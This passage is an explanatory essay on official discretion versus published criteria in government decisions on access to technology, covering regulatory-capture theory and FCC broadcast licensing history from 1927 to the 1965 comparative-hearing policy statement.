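# Official discretion and written criteria in government decisions on access to technology

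## What it means to decide by discretion or by written criteria

Most technologies are available to anyone who can pay for them, but governments restrict access to a few. They decide who may broadcast on a given frequency, who may ship advanced machinery abroad and, in the United States since June 2026, who may use certain AI models. An access decision is a government decision on whether a named person or firm may obtain, use, sell or export a technology. Such a decision can determine whether a firm succeeds or fails. Often some of the applicants are incumbents, meaning firms that already hold a licence, a large share of the market or an established relationship with the deciding agency. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about how officials should choose, and about when incumbents do better than their case deserves.

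Discretion is an official's power to choose among outcomes without a binding rule stated beforehand. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, defined it more broadly in 1969, writing that officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose among courses of action. By that definition, officials can have discretion even when a statute names the grounds for a decision, because an official who never has to explain a refusal can ignore those grounds. Written criteria are published grounds for a decision. They range from a list of factors to fixed numerical thresholds, so an agency can publish criteria and still keep most of its discretion.

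### Ten applicants for three licences

In an invented case, an agency can license three firms to deliver medicines by drone to remote villages, because the air corridor has room for only three. The stated purpose of the licences is safe delivery to as many villages as possible. Ten firms apply. Two of them, the incumbents, already fly helicopters in the region under licences from the same agency.

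The agency can decide without stating its grounds. Officials read the ten applications, perhaps meet some of the applicants, and pick three. The other seven applicants receive refusals without reasons. Neither they nor the legislature that set up the scheme can tell whether a different application would have won.

The agency can instead publish factors without weights: safety record, finances, number of villages served, and experience. Applicants then know what to write about, and an official who picks a firm for its owner's politics has to justify the choice on other grounds. But the agency still has wide discretion. If one firm would serve the most villages and another has the soundest finances, the agency can prefer either. It can defend choosing any firm that ranks first on even one factor by giving that factor the most weight.

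Published thresholds leave less to discretion. The agency announces that an operator needs 5,000 flight hours without an injury, insurance of $10 million and a plan covering at least twenty villages. A firm can check whether it qualifies before spending money on an application, and an outsider can check the agency's decision afterwards. However, the number of firms that qualify may not match the number of licences. With three licences available, the agency still has to choose if six firms pass, and one licence goes unused if only two do. Thresholds alone work best where the number of permissions is not fixed, as with most exports.

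With mechanical allocation, nobody judges the merits. The agency may license the first three firms to apply, draw three names at random, or sell the licences to the three highest bidders. Serving firms in order of arrival helps those that heard about the scheme early. An auction helps firms with money, or with backers who expect the licence to earn it back. In a lottery, each firm has a 30% chance of winning. Of the 120 possible sets of three winners, 56 contain neither incumbent, 56 contain one, and 8 contain both, so both incumbents would win by chance one time in fifteen. Someone must still decide which firms may enter. An agency that runs a lottery among "qualified" firms, and decides privately which firms qualify, still exercises discretion, but at an earlier stage.

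### What a rule costs and when it pays

Lawyers call a precise threshold a rule, and they call an open-ended test, such as "operators must be safe", a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow put this distinction in economic terms that have shaped the debate since. In his account, a rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when an official applies it to what somebody has done.

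*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) again distinguishes when criteria are set from how detailed they are. A rule can be detailed and a standard can be simple, although people tend to picture the opposite. The drone agency could write a rule that requires a different number of flight hours for every weight of aircraft. It could also announce the standard "safe" and then consider only the accident count. People who complain that rules are blunt are therefore often objecting to simple rules, and a more detailed rule may solve the problem.

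A rule usually takes more work to create than a standard, because somebody has to decide the answers in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because each applicant must guess what it means and the agency must interpret it again in each case. The number of cases therefore determines which takes less work overall. The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented cost | Standard | Rule |
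|---|---|---|
| Drafting, paid once | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Agency's work on each application | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| Applicant's work on each application | $11,000 | $3,000 |

For *n* applications, the standard costs $40,000 + $23,000*n* and the rule costs $400,000 + $5,000*n*. The break-even number is the extra cost of drafting the rule divided by what the rule saves on each application, which here is $360,000 divided by $18,000, or 20 applications. The standard is cheaper for the ten drone applicants alone, at $270,000 against $450,000, but the rule is cheaper for a hundred applications, at $900,000 against $2,340,000.

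An agency that considers only its own budget saves $10,000 on each application under the rule, so the rule pays for itself only after 36 applications. Between 20 and 36 applications, officials have a financial reason to keep a standard that costs everyone together more than the rule would, even if their motives are good.

Rapid technological change weakens the case for a rule. If drones change so quickly that the agency must rewrite its thresholds after every fifteen applications, the rule never breaks even. Wrong decisions also affect the comparison. If the rule leads to five more wrong decisions in every hundred than the standard does, and each costs $100,000, the saving per application drops from $18,000 to $13,000 and the rule saves money overall only from the 28th application. At eighteen more wrong decisions in every hundred, the saving disappears. Counting mistakes can equally favour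 the rule, since tired or biased officials make mistakes under standards.

Kaplow considered conduct as well as administrative costs. People are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply how it applies to their plans. If the criterion is "5,000 hours without an injury," a drone firm can spend its money on flying those hours, but if it is "suitable experience," the firm may spend the same money on a consultant who claims to know what the agency likes.

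### Davis on confining, structuring and checking

Kaplow was mostly concerned with cost, and Davis with injustice to individuals. In his 1969 book, *Discretionary Justice*, Davis asked how a legal system could minimize the injustice that comes from discretionary power. He proposed abolishing the discretion that government does not need, and confining, structuring and checking the rest.

Confining discretion means setting the boundaries of the power. In the drone case, a statute might let the agency license only firms with an aviation certificate and forbid it to revoke a licence without a hearing. Structuring discretion means guiding how officials use the power within those boundaries. Here Davis wanted openness above all, in plans, policy statements, findings, reasons and precedents. The seven losing firms could then read why they lost and compare their treatment with earlier cases. Checking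 discretion means having a second official or a court review what the first official did.

Davis wanted this only to "the optimum degree for each power in each set of circumstances", as quoted in *Culp: Discretionary Justice* (Reiss, 1970), a review of his book. He thought injustice is rare where rules guide officials and almost as rare where principles limit their discretion. The worst injustice, in his view, occurs where little or nothing guides the decision and "political or other favoritism" can enter. If he was right, an agency can get most of the benefit by publishing the factors it considers and giving reasons, without having to set exact thresholds.

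Albert Reiss, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, replied that these were empirical claims and that Davis had offered no evidence for them. Davis's book did not compare any agency before and after it adopted his reforms, and it gave no method for finding the optimum. Reiss also doubted that rules reduce discretion as reliably as Davis supposed, because more detailed rules give officials more rules to choose among, and officials can find informal ways around every formal procedure. He thought openness was probably the most valuable of the safeguards and also the easiest to subvert, since the people in an open hearing can settle the matter beforehand in private. He still called many of Davis's proposals eminently reasonable.

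### How incumbents gain under either method

The best-known account of why experienced parties do well comes from the study of courts. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguished "repeat players", who litigate often, from "one-shotters", who rarely do. In Galanter's *Afterword Explaining Litigation*, the advantages of repeat players include expertise, low start-up costs, credibility in bargaining and informal relations with the people who run the institution. A later article, *Do the 'Haves' Still Come out Ahead?*, includes hearing examiners among those people and notes that a repeat player can "educate" them. Galanter was writing about litigation, so applying the account to licensing is an inference, but a small one, because an agency that chooses among applicants also deals with some of them often and others rarely.

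These advantages grow when the agency doesn't state the grounds for its decisions, even if no official intends that result. The two helicopter firms know the licensing officials and can call to ask what the agency is worried about this year. They have also been parties to past decisions. If the agency has quietly refused every firm without a local maintenance base, an incumbent may have learned this from its own refusal years ago, while a newcomer will learn it from a refusal that puts it out of business.

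The incumbent can also afford to wait longer. If a decision takes fourteen months and a newcomer has cash for twelve, the newcomer runs out of money first. The incumbent has helicopter revenue, so it can survive a rejection and apply again. Delay costs money even for firms that outlast it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler cited a finding by Robert Gerwig that gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs of federal price reviews, including delay.

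Written criteria close some of these routes and open others. An agency drafting thresholds will naturally consult the firms that know the business. Stigler gave an example from the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. These limits were clear, easy to apply, and available to truckers and judges in advance, but they still protected the railways.

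Criteria can also favour incumbents even when nobody drafted them for that purpose. A requirement of 5,000 flight hours favours firms that have already flown them, and in a licensed industry a firm often needs a licence to gain experience. Paperwork has a similar effect, because it costs small firms no less than large ones. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The United States requires drug makers to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 imposed costs that led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman allows that rules like these may do good on balance, but their harm to competition still counts against them.

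### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the idea that a regulated industry may come to control its regulator. Economists usually trace it to Stigler's article, although he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He assumed that firms seek political favours as they seek profits, and asked which favours they would want most.

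Stigler argued that an industry would rather have government limit who may enter the business than receive cash, because new firms would arrive to share a cash subsidy and each firm's portion would shrink. A licence that newcomers cannot get avoids this problem. He noted that the US agency in charge of airlines had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938, and that truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates while the number of licensed carriers kept falling. Consumers lose from such arrangements, but each loses too little to make organising worthwhile, whereas a few firms with much at stake will organise readily.

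Stigler's own evidence includes a case in which regulation favored small firms. When the government allocated quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Politics gave small firms more weight than the market would have. Whether a firm gains from capture depends on whether it is already in the industry when the government hands out permissions, and a small firm that is can do very well. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. The phrase "as a rule" makes his thesis a claim about all regulation, which a set of striking cases cannot establish.

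Stigler said little about what happens inside the agency. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1991) models this with a regulated monopoly, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which supervises the agency. In a working-paper version (Laffont and Tirole 1988), the firm knows whether its technology is efficient, and the agency investigates and finds out with some probability. The agency's evidence is hard, so it cannot invent a result, but it can suppress one by telling Congress that the search turned up nothing. Congress cannot distinguish a concealed finding from a failed search.

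An efficient firm profits from that silence, and so has a reason to buy it, because Congress must then pay the firm on terms that would also keep an inefficient one in business. Cash bribes are rare, according to Laffont and Tirole. More often, the firm offers the hope of a later job, friendship, campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency, or freedom from public criticism by the industry. These are all inefficient ways to pay. If a benefit worth $1 to the official costs the firm $(1 + λ), then a firm with a stake of Δ in the decision can offer the official benefits worth at most Δ/(1 + λ). With a hypothetical stake of $6 million and λ equal to 2, the limit is $2 million.

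Congress can respond by rewarding honesty more or by lowering Δ. Laffont and Tirole concluded that Congress should respond to the danger of capture by reducing what interest groups stand to gain or lose. They also found that a group has more power when it wants information withheld from Congress than when it wants it disclosed, which fits a model where an agency can help anyone only by staying silent.

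Laffont and Tirole's model concerns the price and costs of a monopoly, so applying it to a contest among applicants takes some care, but the mechanism seems to carry over. An inspector who discovers that a newcomer's drones are as safe as the incumbent's helicopters can leave the finding out of the file, and no one will notice. Laffont and Tirole measure discretion by how far the decision changes with the agency's report, and by that measure a threshold that outsiders can verify leaves the inspector less influence to sell. Issuing six licences instead of three would also help, by making each one worth less.

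### The case for discretion

One argument for discretion is that detailed rules are not worth the effort of drafting when cases are few or the technology changes quickly. Three other arguments do not depend on that effort.

Drafters cannot write a rule for a case they have not imagined. If an eleventh firm offered a small airship that was safer than any drone and could reach every village, thresholds set in drone flight hours would exclude it. A more detailed rule would not have helped, because the drafters had not thought of airships.

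The government cannot make some facts public. It may have intelligence that an applicant's owner passes equipment to a hostile army but be unable to say so without exposing the source. Publishing the signs that officials look for would also help front companies avoid showing them.

Applicants can also meet the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A firm might fly the required 5,000 hours by circling an empty field, or one owner might apply through three companies and collect all three licences. An official with discretion can recognise these tactics and refuse the application.

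These arguments are good, but they support a narrower power than agencies often claim. An agency could deal with the airship through a waiver clause and a published reason for using it, and with the owner of three companies through a general provision against evasion. Neither requires secrecy. Secret intelligence is the difficult case, because the official knows something that others cannot check, and those are the conditions in which Laffont and Tirole expect an agency to be worth capturing. Review by judges or inspectors with security clearance, which is checking in Davis's sense, would partly solve this problem, but it would not give the refused firm an answer it could contest.

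### Favouritism and earned advantage

Suppose the agency has chosen both helicopter firms. A random draw would produce that result one time in fifteen, which is unusual enough to raise suspicion. But the result does not prove anything improper, because the agency was not supposed to choose at random, and the two firms may have had the best applications.

Favouritism occurs when one applicant does better than another whose case is equally strong under the scheme's stated purpose. If the purpose is safe delivery, a helicopter firm that wins because it has flown for ten years without an accident has earned its advantage. If it wins over an equally safe newcomer because the licensing officer used to work with its director, that is favouritism. Written criteria can also produce favouritism without a biased decision-maker. This happens when a firm wins on a criterion that has no bearing on safety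 or on villages served, such as total revenue, even if an honest official applied the criterion to everybody alike.

Experience is harder to classify. Ten years of safe operation are real evidence of safety, so they count as merit given the purpose of the present scheme. But if a firm got its first licence through a friend, its record is partly the result of that favour. A decision that credits the record can be fair to today's ten applicants and still carry forward the earlier unfairness.

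A single decision seldom gives enough evidence to tell these apart. Reiss remarked that it is often far easier to show that an employer discriminates than to show how discrimination happened in a particular case. The same holds for licences. One newcomer's loss has a dozen possible explanations, but fewer of them could account for a hundred losses to firms with equal records. Economists have built statistical tests on that principle. Such comparisons require a purpose definite enough for judging whether two cases are equally strong, such as "safe delivery to as many villages as possible" rather than an undefined "public interest".

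## Radio and television licences under an undefined public interest, 1927 to 1965

The US Radio Act of 1927 required officials to grant a broadcasting licence whenever doing so would serve "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress did not define the phrase, which was too vague for anyone to check a decision against.

Radio stations had to be kept apart because two on the same frequency in one area interfere with each other, and by 1926 nobody had clear authority to prevent this. The Commerce Department had been assigning frequencies under a 1912 statute written for point-to-point messages, but federal courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that Congress had given it no real discretion over licences. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, describe how Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, gave up without appealing the second ruling and let the interference spread.

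In the *Oak Leaves* case of 1926, an Illinois court dealt with radio interference without licences by ordering a newer station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from an older one. The judge reasoned that the first user of a frequency had a right to it, like a homesteader on unclaimed land. Congress rejected that approach in the Radio Act, which created a Federal Radio Commission whose licences gave the holder no ownership of the frequency. The Communications Act of 1934 passed the Radio Act's public interest standard to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has licensed non-federal use of the spectrum ever since.

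Congress barred foreign-controlled companies from holding licences, required a fair spread of service among the states, and forbade censorship of programmes. But it did not say whether regulators should prefer a local owner to an experienced one from elsewhere, or whether owning the town's newspaper should count for or against an applicant. William Ray, who ran the FCC's complaints division for seventeen years, quotes former chairman Newton Minow as writing that the term "public interest" "has never been satisfactorily defined" (Ray (1990), *FCC*, introduction).

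The first beneficiaries were commercial stations with general programming. "There is not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought," the Federal Radio Commission said in 1928, in a passage that Moss and Fein reprint. It reasoned that a station devoted to one creed would have an unfair advantage over creeds without a station, so believers of every kind should seek time on the existing general stations. Moss and Fein have little doubt that policy favoured commercial broadcasters over religious and ideological ones from the beginning. They add that this could reflect several motives, including hostility to labour, friendliness to large companies and a sincere fear of monopoly. Since the commission gave a reason and applied it to a whole class of stations, the preference alone doesn't prove favouritism. If the purpose was general programming, a commercial station had a stronger case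 than a church station. It is harder to tell whether officials chose that purpose because it suited the commercial stations.

### The comparative hearing

The FCC could grant a licence without a hearing, but it had to offer the applicant a hearing before refusing a licence. These provisions conflicted when two applicants wanted the same frequency. In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilocycles. Two months later Ashbacker Radio, which had a station in nearby Muskegon, asked to switch to the same frequency. In June the FCC granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and, on the same day, scheduled a hearing for Ashbacker.

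In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), the Supreme Court held that such a hearing was an empty formality, because Ashbacker could now win only by displacing Fetzer, and newcomers rarely displaced an established licensee. The Court ruled that when two genuine applications exclude each other, the FCC must hear both before it grants either. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the FCC had already considered both applications and that judges were imposing court procedures on an agency that Congress had set up to work differently. The ruling required the FCC to compare competing applicants but did not specify the criteria.

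From then on, the FCC chose among rivals for one licence through a comparative hearing, which resembled a trial. FCC staff first screened the applications and confirmed that granting one would rule out the others. The FCC then listed the issues and sent all the applicants to a single hearing before an examiner, an employee who acted much like a judge. The applicants presented evidence about their owners, finances and plans. They had a strong incentive to promise better programmes than their rivals, since an ambitious schedule was easy to write and the winner could quietly drop it later.

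The examiner next wrote an initial decision that compared the applicants factor by factor. By the 1950s the FCC customarily preferred owners who lived locally, would manage the station themselves ("integration") and had no other newspapers or stations ("diversification"). It also considered civic activity, broadcasting experience and proposed programmes. In a Portland contest reported by Television Digest (1960), an examiner preferred one company for its local stockholders' civic activities, its principals' wider business interests and its better broadcasting record. He declined to explain the importance of these factors again as though his decision were "a work of seminal originality".

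An applicant who lost before the examiner could then go to the commissioners, who could weigh everything again. The Badger Television Company won Channel 3 in Madison, Wisconsin, before the examiner but lost it when the commissioners overturned him, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting. The commissioners also disagreed among themselves. In a Baltimore case, the majority treated common ownership with a newspaper as one factor among several, while the chairman, Wayne Coy, thought diversification of ownership should be nearly decisive. An FCC witness told Congress that a newspaper owner would lose to a rival who was equal in every other respect, according to Broadcasting Telecasting (1956), but applicants were seldom so evenly matched.

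The last stage was the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Its chief judge, David Bazelon, later recalled in *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that the court used to require only that the FCC name the factors behind a decision with reasonable clarity. The judges would then let the decision stand, even if it was illogical under the FCC's own policy or contradicted earlier decisions.

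Television cases took an average of about fourteen months from the end of screening to a final grant. An appeal could add years, and only firms with other income could easily wait that long. The FCC awarded Channel 6 in Beaumont, Texas, in August 1954 and was still reaffirming the award in November 1960, when a losing applicant appealed again, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *The Enterprise Company*.

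### Schwartz's study of television awards

Bernard Schwartz, a law professor at New York University, examined the television awards in a 1959 article, *Comparative Television and the Chancellor's Foot*. The title alludes to an old joke that English equity judges decided by conscience, and that consciences differ as much as feet. Schwartz was not a neutral observer, since he had been chief counsel to the House subcommittee investigating the FCC until its members dismissed him in February 1958.

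Three of the customary factors usually helped the smaller, less wealthy applicant. The cases in Schwartz's article divide as follows, with some counted under more than one factor.

| Factor | Cases | Factor prevailed | Larger applicant won despite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local residence | 23 | 11 | 12 |
| Owners managing the station | 35 | 21 | 14 |
| No other media interests | 19 | 10 | 9 |

An applicant who read these decisions could not have known whether recruiting local owners was worth the effort. Some of the variation may be legitimate, because other factors can rightly outweigh any single one. The figures do not suggest a general bias toward big firms, which would have won far more often if the FCC had always favoured the wealthier applicant. The hearings probably gave some small applicants licences they would have lost at an auction.

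Schwartz found stronger evidence in nearly identical cases, where the FCC had chosen a newspaper in one and the newspaper's rival in another. He argued that party politics explained differences that the FCC's stated factors could not. By his count, some nine Democratic newspapers failed to get television licences during the Eisenhower administration, while eight papers that were Republican, or Democratic but supported Eisenhower, succeeded. Only one paper won a channel after supporting Adlai Stevenson, Eisenhower's Democratic opponent, in the election before the FCC decided its case. That paper had applied jointly with a leading pro-Eisenhower paper.

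How suspicious this looks depends on how many rivals each paper faced. All nine Democratic papers would lose by luck once in 512 times if each had an even chance of winning, about once in 38 times if each had one chance in three, and about once in 13 times if each had one chance in four. A proper test would also need the number of Eisenhower papers that applied and lost. Still, careless officials would probably disappoint both parties' papers, so the pattern, unlike the table, points toward favouritism. The apparent advantage went to political allies, who might or might not be incumbents.

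### The Johnson family's station

Claudia "Lady Bird" Johnson bought KTBC, a radio station in Austin, Texas, in 1943, while her husband Lyndon was a congressman. She paid $17,500, according to Broadcast Pioneers' *Lady Bird Johnson & Frank Ford*. J. C. Kellam, who later ran the family's broadcasting company, said in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1970) that she had money to invest from a trust her mother had set up and that her husband considered broadcasting a good investment.

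The FCC treated Lady Bird Johnson's radio station more favourably after she bought it. Slate's *The Honest Graft of Lady Bird Johnson* (2007) summarises the findings of Lyndon Johnson's biographer Robert Caro. The previous owners had suffered five years of delays and unfavourable rules at the FCC. Under Mrs. Johnson, the station soon got permission to broadcast around the clock instead of only in daylight, and to move to a clearer frequency that reached 38 surrounding counties. In 1945 the FCC let it increase its power fivefold, extending its reach to 63 counties. Lyndon Johnson had telephoned an FCC official, who remembered that he "wouldn't take no for an answer". Johnson had also recently helped to save the agency from abolition.

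This comparison is unusually informative because the town, the station and the agency stayed the same while the owner changed. It makes favouritism likely, though the new owners may also have submitted better plans. A stronger test would compare KTBC with stations bought at about the same time by people with no relative in Congress.

The evidence about television, which made the Johnsons far richer, is weaker. In 1952 the FCC allotted Austin a single commercial channel in the VHF band, the more valuable of the two television bands, and only the Johnsons applied for it. Ray thought their political influence made a rival application pointless. Frank Stanton, a CBS executive, rejected this explanation in an oral history held by Columbia University Libraries (2006). He said FCC staff had drawn up the channel plan without Johnson's involvement, and hardly anyone wanted such an expensive business.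 Stanton was an interested witness, since he had approved Johnson's request to carry CBS programmes on KTBC radio.

But other evidence supports him. The Texas Observer (1959) quoted a businessman who had looked into the matter and found no sign that Johnson had kept a second channel out of Austin. Broadcasting Telecasting (1953) listed eleven stations whose owners had given up their permits, chiefly for economic reasons, including an Austin station in the less valuable UHF band. No rival applied, so there was no equally strong application that the FCC could have treated worse. If Johnson's influence mattered, it did so by discouraging people from applying, which leaves almost no record.

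One FCC employee told Time's *The Presidency* that nobody had pressed him on Johnson's behalf, but that the pressure was obvious when the applicant was called the LBJ Company. Private firms may have felt the same pressure. When the Johnsons bought a failing UHF station in Waco in 1954, CBS dropped its talks with the town's new VHF station and gave its programmes to the Johnsons' station. ABC soon did the same. The VHF station eventually gave the Johnsons 29 percent of its stock in exchange for their station and its network contracts.

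### Miami Channel 10

Four companies applied for Channel 10 in Miami, and on February 8, 1957, the FCC chose Public Service Television, a subsidiary of National Airlines. A year later the House Subcommittee on Legislative Oversight learned that Thurman Whiteside, a Miami lawyer, had given money to Commissioner Richard Mack, who had voted for the airline's subsidiary. Broadcasting Telecasting (1958) reported that Schwartz called Whiteside a "fixer" for National Airlines. Mack said Whiteside was a lifelong friend and denied selling his vote, but he resigned in March 1958.

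Federal prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy. The jury deadlocked after almost fourteen weeks of trial, with eleven of twelve jurors for conviction, Krakow reported in the Miami Herald. The court later set a second trial for October 1960, but no jury convicted Mack.

Two of the three losing applicants had also looked for ways to influence the decision outside the hearing. Mack testified that Colonel Katzentine, whose local radio station WKAT had applied for the channel, had approached him before he joined the FCC. Katzentine testified that an intermediary had told him Mack's vote was "pledged" to National. The intermediary denied this.

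In March 1958 the FCC asked the D.C. Circuit to return the case for a new inquiry. The commission concluded in July 1960 that Public Service, WKAT and a third applicant, North Dade Video, had each tried to influence the result outside the hearing record. It disqualified all three and awarded the channel to the fourth applicant, L. B. Wilson, but on a licence of only four months, so that new applicants could compete for the full term. The court approved the decision in *WKAT, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1961). Public Service was still broadcasting almost four years after the tainted award.

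The case is strong evidence of corrupt attempts to obtain a licence. It is much weaker evidence of who deserved the channel, because neither the FCC nor the court decided whether Public Service had originally been the weakest applicant or the best. L. B. Wilson won because it was qualified and had played no part in the misconduct. The vague factors still mattered, because a commissioner with a private reason to prefer one applicant could usually cite one of them to justify the choice.

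The subcommittee found a good deal of hospitality beyond the Miami case, and its report described private contacts with interested parties, loans, gifts, and industry-paid travel for some commissioners and their wives. NBC acknowledged giving commissioners colour televisions and transistor radios, and it had sent 51 Christmas presents to FCC personnel in 1956 alone. The FCC opened a formal inquiry into the award of Channel 9 in Orlando, and Television Digest (1958) expected it to open inquiries into many others, however flimsy the allegations. The magazine had also suspected that Schwartz might have little beyond the Mack case. The gifts show how easily broadcasters could reach the people who judged them, but they do not establish that any particular licence went to the wrong firm.

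### Private visits and a late letter

An applicant could gain an unfair advantage without paying anyone. In 1957 the FCC moved Channel 2 from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis, Missouri, and let a St. Louis company, Signal Hill, use it temporarily. Signal Hill's president, Harry Tenenbaum, admitted to the House subcommittee that he had visited the commissioners one by one in their offices while the matter was pending. He had also taken each of them to lunch at some point, and given each a turkey in both 1955 and 1956.

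The most damaging contact was a letter that Tenenbaum sent privately to each commissioner seven weeks after the deadline for comments. Congress required a fair distribution of service among the states, and opponents of the move argued that it would deprive Illinois of its fair share. Tenenbaum wrote that the channel would reach 166,700 more Illinois homes from St. Louis than from Springfield. His opponents could not dispute the figure because they did not know he had offered it. They were also partly at fault, because Springfield's mayor had spoken to several commissioners himself.

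The D.C. Circuit had already upheld the move, finding that the FCC had weighed the factors and reached a reasoned decision. Government lawyers then told the Supreme Court about Tenenbaum's testimony, and the justices sent the case back. In *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States* (1959), the appeals court threw out the FCC decision it had earlier upheld. The FCC argued that private conversations did not invalidate the result because it had been making a general rule about channels. The court answered that the proceeding also settled rival claims to "a valuable privilege", and that fairness required the FCC to conduct it in the open. Tenenbaum's letter had also broken the FCC's own deadline.

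These events show a limit of the openness that Kenneth Culp Davis would later recommend. The FCC published its reasons, and three judges found them adequate without knowing that the winning side had privately supplied an argument on the central question.

### Better standards or the highest bid

In late 1958, Broadcasting Telecasting quoted a Minnesota law professor as telling Congress that many good men wanted to play by the rules but "can't find the rules". It called him Kenneth W. Culp, but he was almost certainly Davis.

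Henry Friendly, a federal judge, developed that complaint in a 1962 lecture at Harvard called *The Federal Administrative Agencies: The Need for Better Definition of Standards*. Randolph (1999) credits him with vast practical experience of how the agencies worked. Friendly argued that agencies should make their standards definite enough for people to predict most decisions and understand the reasons for them. Agencies would then treat people in similar situations alike. Officials would also find it easier to resist pressure, because missing standards invite attempts at influence. An agency could define its terms without waiting for Congress, through rules, policy statements or a consistent line of decisions.

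Friendly's remedy, a definite standard, would address the inconsistency in Schwartz's table. It would not have stopped Whiteside from giving money to Mack, but it would have made a bought vote harder to disguise. In 1963 the Administrative Conference, a government advisory body, proposed a fixed order of priorities under which the same kinds of applicant would always win, according to Television Digest (1963). The FCC published its own criteria for comparative hearings in 1965.

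The economist Ronald Coase wanted to abolish the contest instead. In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), he attacked the belief that scarcity required officials to hand out frequencies. He pointed out that almost everything of value is scarce, including land, and that nobody can grow wheat on a field while others park cars there. Landowners avoid that conflict because each has an exclusive right to a plot and can sell it. If the government defined similar rights to frequencies and sold them to the highest bidders, prices would determine who used them. In a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), Coase added that prices were especially useful for choosing among uses as different as those of police forces, taxi companies, oil prospectors and broadcasters, all of whom wanted frequencies.

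The law student Leo Herzel had made a similar proposal some years earlier, but the idea remained far outside respectable opinion. When Coase presented it to the FCC in 1959, the first question was whether it was all "a big joke", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*.

Selling licences would also reduce the reward for influence. Suppose a licence is worth $6 million. If officials give it away, an applicant could gain by spending up to that amount to win their favour. If the applicant must pay $5.5 million at an honest auction, only $500,000 of profit is left to compete for. Laffont and Tirole's advice to reduce the stakes of a decision also supports selling licences.

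Coase believed that Congress chose licensing because it misunderstood the economics. In 1990 the economist Thomas Hazlett disputed this, arguing that lawmakers knew about property rights from cases such as *Oak Leaves* and deliberately rejected them. In his account, the Radio Act was a bargain in which established broadcasters accepted public-interest duties in return for protection from newcomers, while politicians gained influence over a powerful medium.

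Moss and Fein accept that Congress understood the alternative but think it had a better reason to reject it. Frequencies were few and radio seemed likely to have enormous political influence, so a market might have let a handful of owners dominate public debate. One congressman called radio "the most potent political instrument of the future". Another, Luther Johnson of Texas, said that opponents of a trust that bought every newspaper in the country could start new ones, but would have no frequencies left if it bought the stations. Senator James Couzens worried that a single company could buy up the Chicago stations one at a time. Moss and Fein compare a market in frequencies to a market in votes, which would ruin an election even though it would allocate votes efficiently.

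Moss and Fein also cite the ban on foreign ownership, which is hard to explain with Hazlett's theory. Established broadcasters had nothing obvious to gain from a rule that reduced the number of people who could buy their stations. But Moss and Fein concede that two facts fit Hazlett's theory better than their own account. The government did not enlarge the broadcast band, which pleased the big radio companies, and it regulated every user of radio, including many with no influence on public opinion. They also admit that a coherent argument in a legislative record cannot prove that the people who made it were sincere.

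Their reply is more convincing as an explanation of why Congress distrusted a market than as a defence of the licensing that followed. Fear of concentrated ownership is a good reason to limit how many stations one owner may hold, but not to leave the other grounds for a decision undefined. The government can write such a limit into an auction as well as into a hearing. Official choice also did not reliably keep broadcasting out of a few political hands. In Austin, for example, the only VHF channel went to the family of a sitting senator.

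## Published criteria, lotteries and auctions for American spectrum, 1965 to 1994

In July 1965 the FCC explained how it would compare applicants for new stations. Its Policy Statement on Comparative Broadcast Hearings set two objectives: the best practicable service to the public and the widest possible spread of control over the mass media. Kahn reprints the statement in *Documents of American Broadcasting* and agrees with critics who had called the FCC's earlier decisions inconsistent and arbitrary.

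| Factor | Importance | How the FCC would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification of media ownership | Primary | Other stations and newspapers count against an applicant, especially large ones near the town |
| Full-time work by owners ("integration") | Substantial | Credit for owners in posts such as general manager or news director, more if they live locally, slightly more if they have experience |
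| Proposed programmes | Only if plans differ greatly | Normally no evidence at the hearing |
| Past broadcasting record | Substantial if unusual | An average record counts for nothing |
| Efficient use of the frequency | Not stated | Engineering advantages, where the facts warrant it |
| Character | Demerit or disqualification | Only if the FCC adds the issue to the hearing |

Applicants could also ask the FCC to consider any other relevant and substantial matter.

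The statement removed some of the old grounds for a decision. In the Portland contest of 1960, the examiner had preferred one company partly for its principals' wider business interests, which the FCC now refused to consider. The FCC also ended most competition over programme promises, because rival plans tended to look alike. On paper, the new criteria disadvantaged incumbents. A firm that owned other stations fared worse on diversification, and its experience counted for little, because the FCC thought emphasising experience might discourage qualified newcomers.

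But the FCC gave the factors no weights. It wrote that they "cannot be assigned absolute values" and that its views might change as its membership changed. Two commissioners still dissented because they thought the statement took too much flexibility away from the FCC and the applicants.

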